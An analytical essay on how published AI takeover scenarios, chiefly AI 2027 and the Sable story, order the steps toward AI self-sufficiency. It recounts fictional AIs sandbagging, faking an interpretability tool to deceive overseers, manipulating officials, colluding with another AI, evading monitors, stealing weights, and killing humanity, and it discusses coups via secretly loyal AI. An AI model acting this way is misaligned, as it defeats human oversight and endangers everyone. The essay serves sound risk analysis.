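# How published AI takeover scenarios order the steps to physical self-sufficiency

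## What self-sufficiency means and how to read a scenario as a sequence

An AI takeover scenario is a written account of how AI systems could gain power over humanity against the wishes of the people who built them. Researchers and forecasters have published many of these, ranging in length from a paragraph to a third of a book. In almost all of them, the AI starts as software in data centres that people own, power and repair, and must somehow stop depending on those people. In some scenarios the AI gains control of a government early on. In others it gets people to do its physical work, or invents new technology that makes most existing industry unnecessary. In still others, humans automate the economy themselves for ordinary commercial reasons and lose control of it later.

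### What an AI needs from people today

Electricity is the most immediate need, and a growing one. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that data-centre electricity demand rose 17% that year, while electricity demand worldwide rose 3%. Its slides on *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) list the bottlenecks for new data centres: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips, and advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. People make and install all of these, and the waits can last years.

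Existing data centres also need people to replace worn-out equipment. New AI chips depend heavily on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed this dependence in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), where Lee mentioned the thousands of workers in Taiwan who know which settings a particular machine needs. Much of that knowledge isn't in textbooks.

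Chip plants have suppliers of their own, and the chain goes down to the mines. For example, manufacturers use high-purity quartz for the crucibles in which they make the silicon ingots that they slice into wafers. The US Geological Survey (USGS) counted two American producers of this quartz in 2025, both around Spruce Pine, North Carolina (*Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, 2026). An AI that wanted to replace its own hardware without human help would also have to run that part of the chain or find a substitute for it.

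### Cotra's definition

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone for when AIs no longer depend on humans at all, which she calls a completely self-sufficient AI population. It consists of AI systems and the chips, power supply, factories and robots that sustain them. It meets the definition if the AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

The word "indefinitely" makes this a demanding test. For a while the AIs could run more copies of themselves on the same hardware by making their code more efficient, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. After that they would need more wafers, lithography machines (which print circuits onto the wafers), buildings and power plants. Over longer periods they would have to find new materials as old ones became scarce, deal with pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare disasters such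 as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take science well beyond what humans know now.

The milestone depends on deployment as well as capability. Suppose an AI could run power plants through robots, but people still build and maintain the plants. If everyone then died, the AI might be unable to make and place enough robots before the grid failed, though Cotra allows that it might find a creative way out. She considers the deployment requirement an advantage of her definition, because she expects companies throughout the supply chain to race to automate as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future.

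It also explains why takeover scenarios can differ so much even when their AIs are equally clever. Somebody has to put the robots into the power plants. The owners might do it for profit, a government might order it, or the AI might hire or trick people into doing it.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Dependence on humans is a matter of degree. Cotra set out three thresholds for measuring it in a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. The method is to imagine that no human can work in a given sector of the economy any more, and ask how far its output would fall.

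In every major sector so far, removing all the people would cut output by 100%. Farming has tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters, but without people the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve. Cotra guesses that removing the machines instead would cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because humans and machines depend on each other. A sector can therefore depend on machines for most of its output and still be nowhere near able to run without people.

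Let H be the share of output that a sector would lose without its humans, and M the share it would lose without its machines. Adequacy is the first point at which H falls below 100%, so the machines can barely keep the sector running unaided. Parity is the point at which M exceeds H, though humans may still be better at many important subtasks. Supremacy is the point at which H drops below zero, meaning that output would rise if the humans left. Chess has already reached this stage, since a human partner adds expense to a chess program without improving its play.

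Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for the rest. AI research means designing and training better systems, and AI production means the physical chain of chips, chip plants, equipment makers and power stations.

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without humans, research still advances, very slowly | Without humans, the chain still turns out some chips and power |
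| Parity | Losing the AIs would hurt research more than losing the humans | Losing the AIs and robots would hurt output more than losing the human workers |
| Supremacy | Research would go faster without humans | Output would grow faster without humans |

Bare self-sufficiency is close to adequacy in AI production, but it also requires that the production chain not stop after a year or two for lack of a spare part. Supremacy in production goes far beyond bare self-sufficiency. Cotra writes that by then every country would rely on an entirely automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to.

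She also expects AI to reach supremacy in research first. The resulting AIs would then learn physical skills from much less data than today's systems need, and production would depend mainly on deploying AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to operate. Several of the takeover scenarios make the same assumption, and critics who know about factories tend to dispute it.

Observers would have trouble dating these milestones. Nobody would hand research over to AIs as soon as they could barely manage it, so AIs could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Cotra expects similar uncertainty around self-sufficiency, with robots doing most of the work and no one sure how easily the few remaining humans could be replaced. A scenario in which the AI becomes self-sufficient in a given month therefore probably makes the transition look more clear-cut than it would be.

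### Three events that need not coincide

Readers can easily confuse self-sufficiency with the point of no return, after which humans could no longer stop the AI, or with the open break, when the AI begins to act openly against humans.

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the point of no return is the date that matters for planning, and that it could come years before any AI visibly holds power. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe and rival developers will soon release their own. In another, AI is weak at everything except persuasion, and persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. He defines the point of no return slightly more broadly than above, as the loss of any real ability to reduce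 the risk, including by political means. He adds that this loss may happen gradually over several years rather than at a single moment. In a separate post arguing against defining AI timelines by economic growth, he wrote that the point of no return could come well before or well after growth speeds up, but more likely before.

The order can change. In a hypothetical case, a country lets one AI system manage its ports, power grid and purchasing.

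- By 2031 the ministries rely on the system so heavily that no government could switch it off and get through the winter. Robots take over the last human jobs in the power and chip plants in 2036. The system first defies its owners in 2037.
- The system defies its owners in 2031, while the army could still cut its power. The cabinet argues for a month, and by the end of it half the officer corps has sided with the system. Human crews then staff the plants until 2041, because their pay and food depend on it.
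- Robots run the entire chain by 2031 and the system obeys every order. The government keeps a reliable means of shutting it down until 2035, when parliament scraps it to save money. The open break never comes, because the system gets what it wants without one.

The last version fits Cotra's definition, odd as it may look, because her test concerns what AIs could do if all humans were dead, not whether living humans could still switch them off. In her forecasts for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, she gave separate probabilities for self-sufficient AI (2.5%) and an unrecoverable loss of control (0.5%).

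An AI has to become self-sufficient before it kills everyone if it is to survive, as Cotra points out, because its power stations would shut down without people to run them. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, reached the same requirement for a different reason in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). Society would collapse before the last people died, and the AI would need to keep working through the collapse to kill the survivors. Unlike Cotra's argument, this one applies even to an AI that doesn't care whether it goes on existing.

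An AI could rule over people without being self-sufficient, because people could keep staffing the power stations. Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly hold firm control of the world while still needing humans for key physical tasks. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt also distinguishes takeover from extinction. He defines takeover as misaligned AIs (systems that go badly against their developers' intentions) seizing effectively all power, and puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at around 25%. One reason the AIs might spare people is to keep human allies through a transition period. Greenblatt attributes most of the extinction risk, about 15 of the 25 percentage points, to the industrial expansion that would follow a takeover, with people dying largely as a by-product.

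A very long time could pass between humans losing control and dying out. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer's work, argues that an AI that had secured control would not need to hurry. A scenario that ends in extinction therefore contains at least two claims about timing, one about when humans lose control and one about when they die, and evidence that the first would happen early does little to support an early extinction.

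### Four milestones for comparing the stories

Authors use different vocabularies, and four milestones make their sequences comparable.

Software superiority is the stage when an AI outperforms the best humans at AI research and most other cognitive work but still depends on hardware that humans run. In Cotra's terms, AI research is near supremacy and AI production has not yet reached adequacy.

Human proxies are people who do physical work for an AI because it pays, persuades, deceives or coerces them, or because they depend on it. Harmless versions already exist. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) discusses a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Proxies may not need much expertise. Cotra and Lee considered a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee,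 who was more sceptical than Cotra about robots, thought this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything that people do.

State capture means that an AI, or a small group using AI, effectively controls a government's decisions, whether or not officials know it. A captured government may look normal from outside, with the same ministers making similar speeches.

Autonomous industry consists of mines, power plants, chip plants and factories that run and expand without human labour. It is the physical half of self-sufficiency, and to provide that half it must cover the whole supply chain. A country could have a lot of autonomous industry, such as unstaffed car factories and driverless trucks, but its AI would not be self-sufficient if its chips still came from human-run plants abroad.

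Most of the scenarios put software superiority first. AI research happens on computers, and AI companies are already automating as much of it as they can, so an AI can get very good at it without doing any physical work. The exceptions are stories of slow change, in which AI spreads through the economy without a dramatic lead in research, and control slips away without anyone noticing when. The scenarios differ mainly in what comes after software superiority. The other three milestones can follow it in six different orders, and a scenario can also leave one out. *AI 2027*, for instance, puts state capture before the robot factories.

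### How much weight a story can bear

The published texts also differ in purpose. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast. They call it their best guess and give predictive accuracy as the goal. They wrote it one period at a time, then threw the result away and did it again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The dates need some care because 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and their median estimates were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added in November 2025. The story has two endings, so it contains two sequences.

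The middle part of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is an illustration that follows a fictional AI named Sable. They say in the book's online *Resources for Part II* that the story is not a prediction, and in *Why did you pick this setup?* that they chose its opening because it was plausible and easy to write. The book as a whole is a warning about a future they hope readers will prevent. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. That scenario is a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, described the new scenario as a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

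These purposes affect what counts as a failure. If events happen in a different order from the scenario's, a forecast was wrong, but an illustration is still nearly as useful, and a warning may have succeeded because people acted on it.

Each step added to a scenario can only lower the probability of the whole, however vivid it makes the story, because A and B together can never be more probable than A alone. A sequence of eight steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has a probability of 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. Yet people, including experts, tend to find a more detailed story more likely. In a 1982 study published the following year, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would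 suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the combination. The suspension was easier to believe when the invasion gave a reason for it.

Reading several scenarios in a row can also make each one seem more likely than it is. Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, describes an exercise in which the political psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to imagine detailed futures for Canada. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to roughly 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's total was 158%, and the specialists with the most flexible way of thinking did worst. Someone who reads five well-made takeover stories may well give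 each a one-in-three chance, which also adds up to more than 100%.

In an earlier essay, *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky discussed the Istanbul result and worried about futurists who produce detailed and plausible histories of the future. He and Soares defend their own scenario by arguing that many paths lead to the same place, so the ending can be likely even though every particular path is unlikely. The logic is sound, but whether it applies to AI depends on the arguments in the rest of their book. It also supports only the ending, and by relying on it they concede nearly everything about the order of events. Mechanize, a company with a business interest in automation, complains in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on parables where it should have evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of objection that their case rests on their arguments and not on the story,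 which leaves little to dispute about the standing of the story itself.

Tversky and Kahneman also noticed that scenario thinking is biased towards a careful plan succeeding step by step and against it failing, because the plan can fail in many ways that each seem improbable. A takeover can fail because an engineer gets suspicious, a shipment arrives late, or two copies of the AI come into conflict, and none of these makes a compelling story by itself. The same bias makes hopeful scenarios seem more likely, including *AI 2040*, which depends on two governments doing a series of difficult things in the right order.

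Scenarios do have legitimate uses. Tversky and Kahneman say they stimulate the imagination and can establish that an outcome is feasible. Some have also made accurate predictions. Kokotajlo's August 2021 scenario anticipated chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million, and Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. These predictions concerned software, money and policy. Nobody has yet been able to check a prediction about AI running mines or chip plants without people, so the record supports putting software superiority first but offers little guidance on the other three milestones.

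In those cases, it is more useful to examine whether each step needs the one before it. Self-sufficiency before extinction passes this test almost by definition. The claim that an AI must control a government before it can build robot factories quickly is empirical. It depends on facts about land, permits, money and secrecy, and it could be false.

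## State capture first, then robot factories

The race ending of *AI 2027* is the most detailed published account of an AI that wins over a government before it has any factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues based it on what seemed most plausible to them. It runs from the first superhuman programmer in March 2027 to the death of nearly everyone in mid-2030. A fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the field with its models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays a few months behind, helped by spies who steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

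### Software superiority, March to December 2027

In March 2027 Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder, meaning it can do the job of the best human programmer in AI research, faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to about 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster, because other bottlenecks remain and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. By August an AI can do every cognitive task in AI research to the same standard. By November it is vastly better at research than any person, and in December it becomes a superintelligence, much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

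Very little changes in the physical world during these nine months. In August 2027 TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, and people still run the power stations and repair the servers.

Agent-4, which arrives in September, is the first model to work against OpenBrain. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks far more than honesty, so it ends up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, with almost no concern for what humans want. It doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because as long as it looks trustworthy, the company will let it design its successor, which it can secretly make loyal to itself.

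The company's safety team finds signs of this. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety research, as though they had been holding back. Probes of the model's internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and the probes are known for false alarms. The team writes a memo asking the company to shelve Agent-4, and in October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee hears that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind. It votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

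Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's drafts, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that if events move as fast as they do in this part of the plot, there will be no time for public campaigns or legislation, and safety will depend on a handful of company insiders. In the story, the government agreed with OpenBrain in August on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. But the intelligence agencies were mainly worried about an AI that escapes and seeks protection from a foreign power, whereas Agent-4 stays where it is.

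### Why Agent-5 declines an early coup

Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November. Agent-5 learns from internal messages and email what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop the project and what would earn the committee's trust, and it supplies only the second kind. It also produces a fake tool for inspecting an AI's internals, which gives correct results in every test case but wrongly reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most of them do so for hours every day. It slants its advice and arranges favours between politicians.

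Kokotajlo and colleagues don't give Agent-5 hypnotic powers of persuasion, and they claim the story would make sense even if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is believable for the Oversight Committee, which has already voted to continue and is afraid of China, but harder to believe for the country. In July OpenBrain's net approval is −35%, and in October Congress is in revolt. By the end of December politics has become friendlier and the remaining doubters look like cranks. A typical lobbyist wouldn't manage that in two months, so the story probably needs an AI with unusual political skill.

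Kokotajlo and colleagues think Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup in December, but it decides against this because humans could probably still "pull the plug" if they tried. They explain in a footnote that humans still have the advantage in physical power, including nuclear weapons, and that a failed coup could stop the AI permanently or set it back a long way. An AI that plans to settle space also loses only a tiny part of the reachable universe by starting a few years later. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland likewise described the AIs as "not in a rush" and as making sure that they could survive on their own with extremely high probability.

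AI 2027 also says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. This is compatible with the point about the plug if humans are still physically able to pull it but the decision to do so is political. Soldiers could still cut the power to OpenBrain's data centres in January 2028, but somebody would have to give the order. The people with that authority take their advice from Agent-5 and rely on a monitoring system that Agent-5 largely designed. Within a few months, Agent-5 will know everything of consequence that happens in the government, presumably including any plan to shut it down.

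By this point in the story, companies such as Tesla have factories that make robots, but no industry can yet run without people. If every human died that Christmas, Agent-5 would stop running soon afterwards. The point of no return therefore comes a year or more before the AI could survive alone, and two and a half years before it openly breaks with humans.

The date is a judgement about politics that people could reasonably dispute, partly because of the American presidential election of November 2028. In the slowdown ending, the election takes up several scenes, and the candidates argue about who controls the AIs. The race ending leaves the election out, although a new president with different advisers would be an obvious threat to an AI whose position depends on the trust of the old advisers.

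### What the arms race contributes

By mid-2028 Agent-5 controls nearly all of OpenBrain's computing power, and officials almost always accept its recommendations. It convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons, and it promises a defence within months. The Chinese AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. The two AIs have already agreed to support each other against the humans, and they are working together to urge both countries to arm.

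Both governments respond by creating special economic zones, where an AI plans production and the usual regulations don't apply. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high salaries and shares in the new companies. Through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, Agent-5 guides them through every detail of building factories generations ahead of existing ones. The zones make some weapons and consumer goods, but most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028 they produce a million robots a month.

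The human-proxy stage in this sequence is quite short, and the work is legal and well paid. The workers know that an AI is giving the instructions, but they don't know how it plans to use the factories.

The zones also depend heavily on the ordinary economy at first, taking in shipments from it and stripping it for useful equipment. This is one reason Kokotajlo and colleagues think the robot economy could double in less than a year.

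Alexander says a superintelligence in a data centre would have to ask for money, government support and factories. He expects investors to provide the money readily. Factories would be affordable too, since in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined. The race matters most for government support. He argues that if full automation means growth of 50% a year and half-hearted automation means 25%, a country that delays by more than a year or two while its rival goes ahead is committing slow national suicide.

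Alexander's historical model is Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford built for the American government in the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, the plant was completing a bomber every hour. Ford had nearly unlimited money and official backing, capable managers, and existing plants and staff. In *AI 2027*, a superintelligence makes a comparable change in about one year. Alexander says he is sceptical of this but defers to his co-authors' research.

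The race also gives people a reason to hand over tasks they would otherwise keep. American commanders are uncomfortable about taking humans out of military decisions, but they accept it because they believe China won't wait. In November 2027 China's leader offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while winning, and he rejects the offer. If he had accepted it, the case for suspending regulations and building weapons factories at full speed would have been much weaker. The zones might still have appeared for commercial reasons, but probably later and under closer inspection.

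### From the deal to the open break

In 2029 the two countries, both now heavily armed, agree to end the build-up. Their AIs propose the central term of the agreement: replacing both systems with a new one, Consensus-1, that will care about the success of both America and China. The two AIs jointly design Consensus-1 and the hardware that runs it, and each country swaps out its old chips under international monitoring. The humans believe they have secured peace, but Consensus-1 is a bargain between two misaligned AIs, and after the swap it has no rival.

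Late in 2029 the zones are overcrowded with robots, so governments around the world open new zones. Most people either go through the motions of their old jobs or live on a generous basic income. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but people worry less with each week that passes quietly. Consensus-1 keeps waiting because more power makes success more certain.

By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into inhabited areas, and it builds around the people there for about three months. In mid-2030 it decides that people are too much of an obstacle and kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

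AI 2027 gives no date for self-sufficiency. The end of 2028 seems too early, because the zones are still drawing on human industry. By late 2029 only a few niche businesses have anything to sell to the robot economy, such as old equipment for scrap, so Consensus-1 could probably manage without humans. If so, it waited at least another half-year before acting.

### The same factories under human control

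The slowdown ending starts from the same committee meeting, but the 6–4 vote goes the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, and questions isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies contradict one another because they can't coordinate their stories. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4. To protect the American lead, the President uses emergency powers to transfer most of five competitors' computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

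| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee vote, October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Special economic zones | During 2028 | Announced in February 2028, running by May |
| A million robots a month | By the end of 2028 | Projected for mid-2028 |
| American–Chinese deal | 2029 | July 2028 |
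| 2030 | Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone | A coup topples China's government; people begin to settle the solar system |

Industry grows at least as fast in the slowdown ending as in the race ending. American factories build about a million cars a month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a company that bought and converted a tenth of the factories might make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then, so it can pay for the factories with less than 1% of its shares, and the owners are eager to cooperate. AIs stay on the phone with every supplier and watch the factory workers through cameras, telling them where to put each part. Output is on course to reach a million robots a month about half a year earlier than in the race ending.

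Even in *AI 2027*, an AI doesn't have to capture a state to get robot factories. A government that is still in charge, and still afraid of China, builds them just as eagerly. Capture helps Agent-5 by protecting it during the years when people could still cut its power, protection that a loyal AI doesn't need.

Humans still have fairly weak control in the slowdown ending, which is happy mainly because the Americans' alignment methods happened to work. The President chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose" over an immediate compromise with China. AIs steer the negotiations on both sides and write most of the safety case for the superintelligence, Safer-4. The safety team knows that if Safer-4 is misaligned, nobody will find out until it is too late. In 2030 the AIs on both sides help bring about a bloodless, drone-assisted coup in China.

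Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a more robust version, in which humanity would survive even if a slowdown of two or three months were too short to solve alignment, but couldn't make the international politics realistic. *AI 2040* gets the extra time through a verified agreement between America and China. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition would then take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. The transition would still be fast. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe economic growth "roughly doubling every year" under the plan, and only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

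### When people do the capturing

After the slowdown, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the most powerful technology in history. Some of them fantasise about using it to take over the world, but hold back partly because they fear their allies or the AIs might betray them. The committee also lets every member read all logs of conversations with the models, so nobody can plot against the others with superintelligent help. It allows a mostly fair election in 2028, but the scenario leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its power.

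Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs many helpers, including soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the government running afterwards, and any of them might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could make these helpers unnecessary, so that a very small group or even one person could stage a coup, including in an established democracy.

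"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, in which a leader replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. The second is secret loyalty, in which people at an AI developer build systems that appear to serve their customers but actually serve the plotters. The third is exclusive access, in which only a few people have superhuman help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development.

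Automated armed forces make singular and secret loyalties much more dangerous. Suppose a country starts replacing soldiers with robots and drones because its rivals are doing so. Once the machines are stronger than the remaining human troops, military power depends on whom the machines obey. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that they follow his orders without exception, or a few engineers could give them a hidden loyalty that the army's security tests miss and that only appears after deployment. In either case, the plotters no longer need to rely on human soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

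The proposed safeguards follow from the risk factors. AI companies would train systems to refuse to help with coups, audit them for secret loyalties, and share their strongest models with several institutions. Governments would buy the AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier, so that no single company's engineers could subvert the whole army.

Agent-5 captures the government before it gets robots, but the plotters in a coup of this kind need the robots first if they rely on a robot army. Factories with human workers can build an army of drones, so these plotters don't need autonomous industry. Plotters who rely on exclusive access to superhuman political advice could succeed before there are any robots.

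The new ruler would then decide what comes next, and he would have a strong motive to keep automating, because power-station workers can strike and mechanics can sabotage the drones. Each job given to a loyal machine reduces the population's remaining leverage. A dictator could therefore create a self-sufficient AI population for his own security, without any scheming by the AI. If his engineers had made a mistake in training the AI to be loyal, he would find out only after removing everyone who could have helped him.

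### Whether a captured state makes self-sufficiency unnecessary

A captured state would be enough for an AI that wanted only to keep operating and have its instructions followed. Such a state has power stations, ports, an army and millions of workers, and it can order or pay people to keep the data centres running, so the AI might never replace them.

A single captured state has a serious weakness, however, because it depends on other countries. The American AIs in the scenario run mainly on chips from Taiwan, and Chinese hawks are already urging action against the island in August 2027. An independent foreign government could cut off the chip supply or bomb the data centres, whatever the US President believed. Agent-5 removes this threat by making a deal with the Chinese AI, which has gained similar influence in Beijing. If China's AI had been loyal to its government, Agent-5 would have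 had a much stronger reason to build its own factories quickly.

An AI could also lose control of a government it had captured. Elections, illness and quarrels bring new people into office, and the AI would have to win each of them over without arousing suspicion. Owning the supply chain would protect it if it failed to persuade one of them.

Whether an AI goes on to build a robot economy also depends on its goals. The Agent-4 collective wants research and growth on an enormous scale, and an economy that runs on human labour is far too small and slow for that. Its successor kills people because they obstruct construction, much as Greenblatt expects most deaths after a takeover to be a by-product of industrial expansion. An AI with more modest aims could stop after capturing the state, without building a robot economy or causing human extinction.

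### The assumptions behind this order

The sequence needs all of the following to hold, or something close to each of them.

- AI research has to accelerate enormously while the stock of chips grows at its normal rate. Sceptics reply that experiments use up computing power, so more or better researchers would soon be waiting for chips. According to Alexander, the team asked AI researchers how much faster they would go with many AI assistants and the same computing power, and most answered somewhat faster. He expects such gains to compound.
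- The AI's reasoning has to be unreadable. From Agent-3 onwards the models think in streams of numbers instead of English. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that if the first automated researchers still reasoned in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic.
- Officials must have no independent adviser that is as capable as the suspect one. Alexander assumes that freely available models stay a year or two behind, which makes them useless as a check if the whole explosion takes about a year.
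- The Chinese AI must choose to bargain. DeepCent-2 works out in early 2028 what Agent-5 is doing, and it could warn its government. It keeps quiet because it is misaligned too.
- The arms race has to survive a leaked memo, a public backlash and an offer of a treaty.
- Ordinary factories must be able to switch to robots within about a year, using human workers who follow an AI's instructions.
- Everybody else must remain roughly as vulnerable as before. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that other people's defences would improve as well.

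If converting industry took ten years instead of one or two, the AI could still capture the state first, but it would have to keep its hold on Washington through at least two presidential elections and any accidents, leaks and changes of mind along the way. Because a quiet capture would be harder to sustain for that long, the AI might prefer to act before it was self-sufficient and accept the risk that Agent-5 avoids.

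### How the forecast has held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They found that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%. The best score on a well-known coding benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. At 65% of the predicted pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they expected somewhat later dates after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

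Their forecasts have changed considerably since then. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. By August his median was November 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also gave medians of January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, who left a 10% chance of a date after October 2070. They now estimate that real progress is running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

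In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development, while the scenario dates that milestone to August 2027. Their estimates of the chance that an AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

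The 75% grade averages over benchmarks, company valuations, computing power and other quantities, while the five-month lead concerns only how much AI speeds up AI research, one of the measures that had been behind schedule in February. The lead is probably more informative about the software stage, because fast AI research drives the scenario's events throughout 2027.

Neither figure is evidence about robots. Computing power is the most physical of the graded quantities, and human workers built and installed the hardware. The grades also can't show whether senior officials would come to trust a single AI within two months of a national scandal. The race ending's first large prediction about autonomous industry is production of a million robots a month at the end of 2028, and that number could be far too high even if the software stage arrives exactly on time.

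## Human proxies first, with robots replacing them later

An AI that controls no government can still rent servers, hire a technician or pay someone to sign a lease. In *AI 2027*, the workers who build the economic zones arrive only after Agent-5 has won over the US government. Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, never takes control of a government. It works through people for about three years and gets large numbers of robots only after a pandemic has killed many of the workers they replace.

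### Sable's first helpers

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic has just trained a model called Sable and runs it overnight on 200,000 AI chips to test it on hard mathematics problems. These include the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when the book appeared. Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of English. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable's way of thinking changes so much during the sixteen-hour run that Galvanic's monitors stop recognising thoughts about escape. Sable also finds a way to influence its next round of training, so that later copies will cooperate with one another and conceal what they can do. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't, because a proof would attract too much attention.

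Days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies on their networks begin to coordinate, steal the model's weights, and set up an independent copy on 2,000 unmonitored chips. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways Sable could have paid for the chips, most of them criminal, without settling on one. Sable wants to make itself smarter but can't do so safely, because more training might change its goals, the same problem Galvanic had in training Sable. So Sable replaces the company's next public model, Sable-mini, with a version it designed itself. Once Galvanic has released that version, Sable can pay individual attention to practically anyone on Earth.

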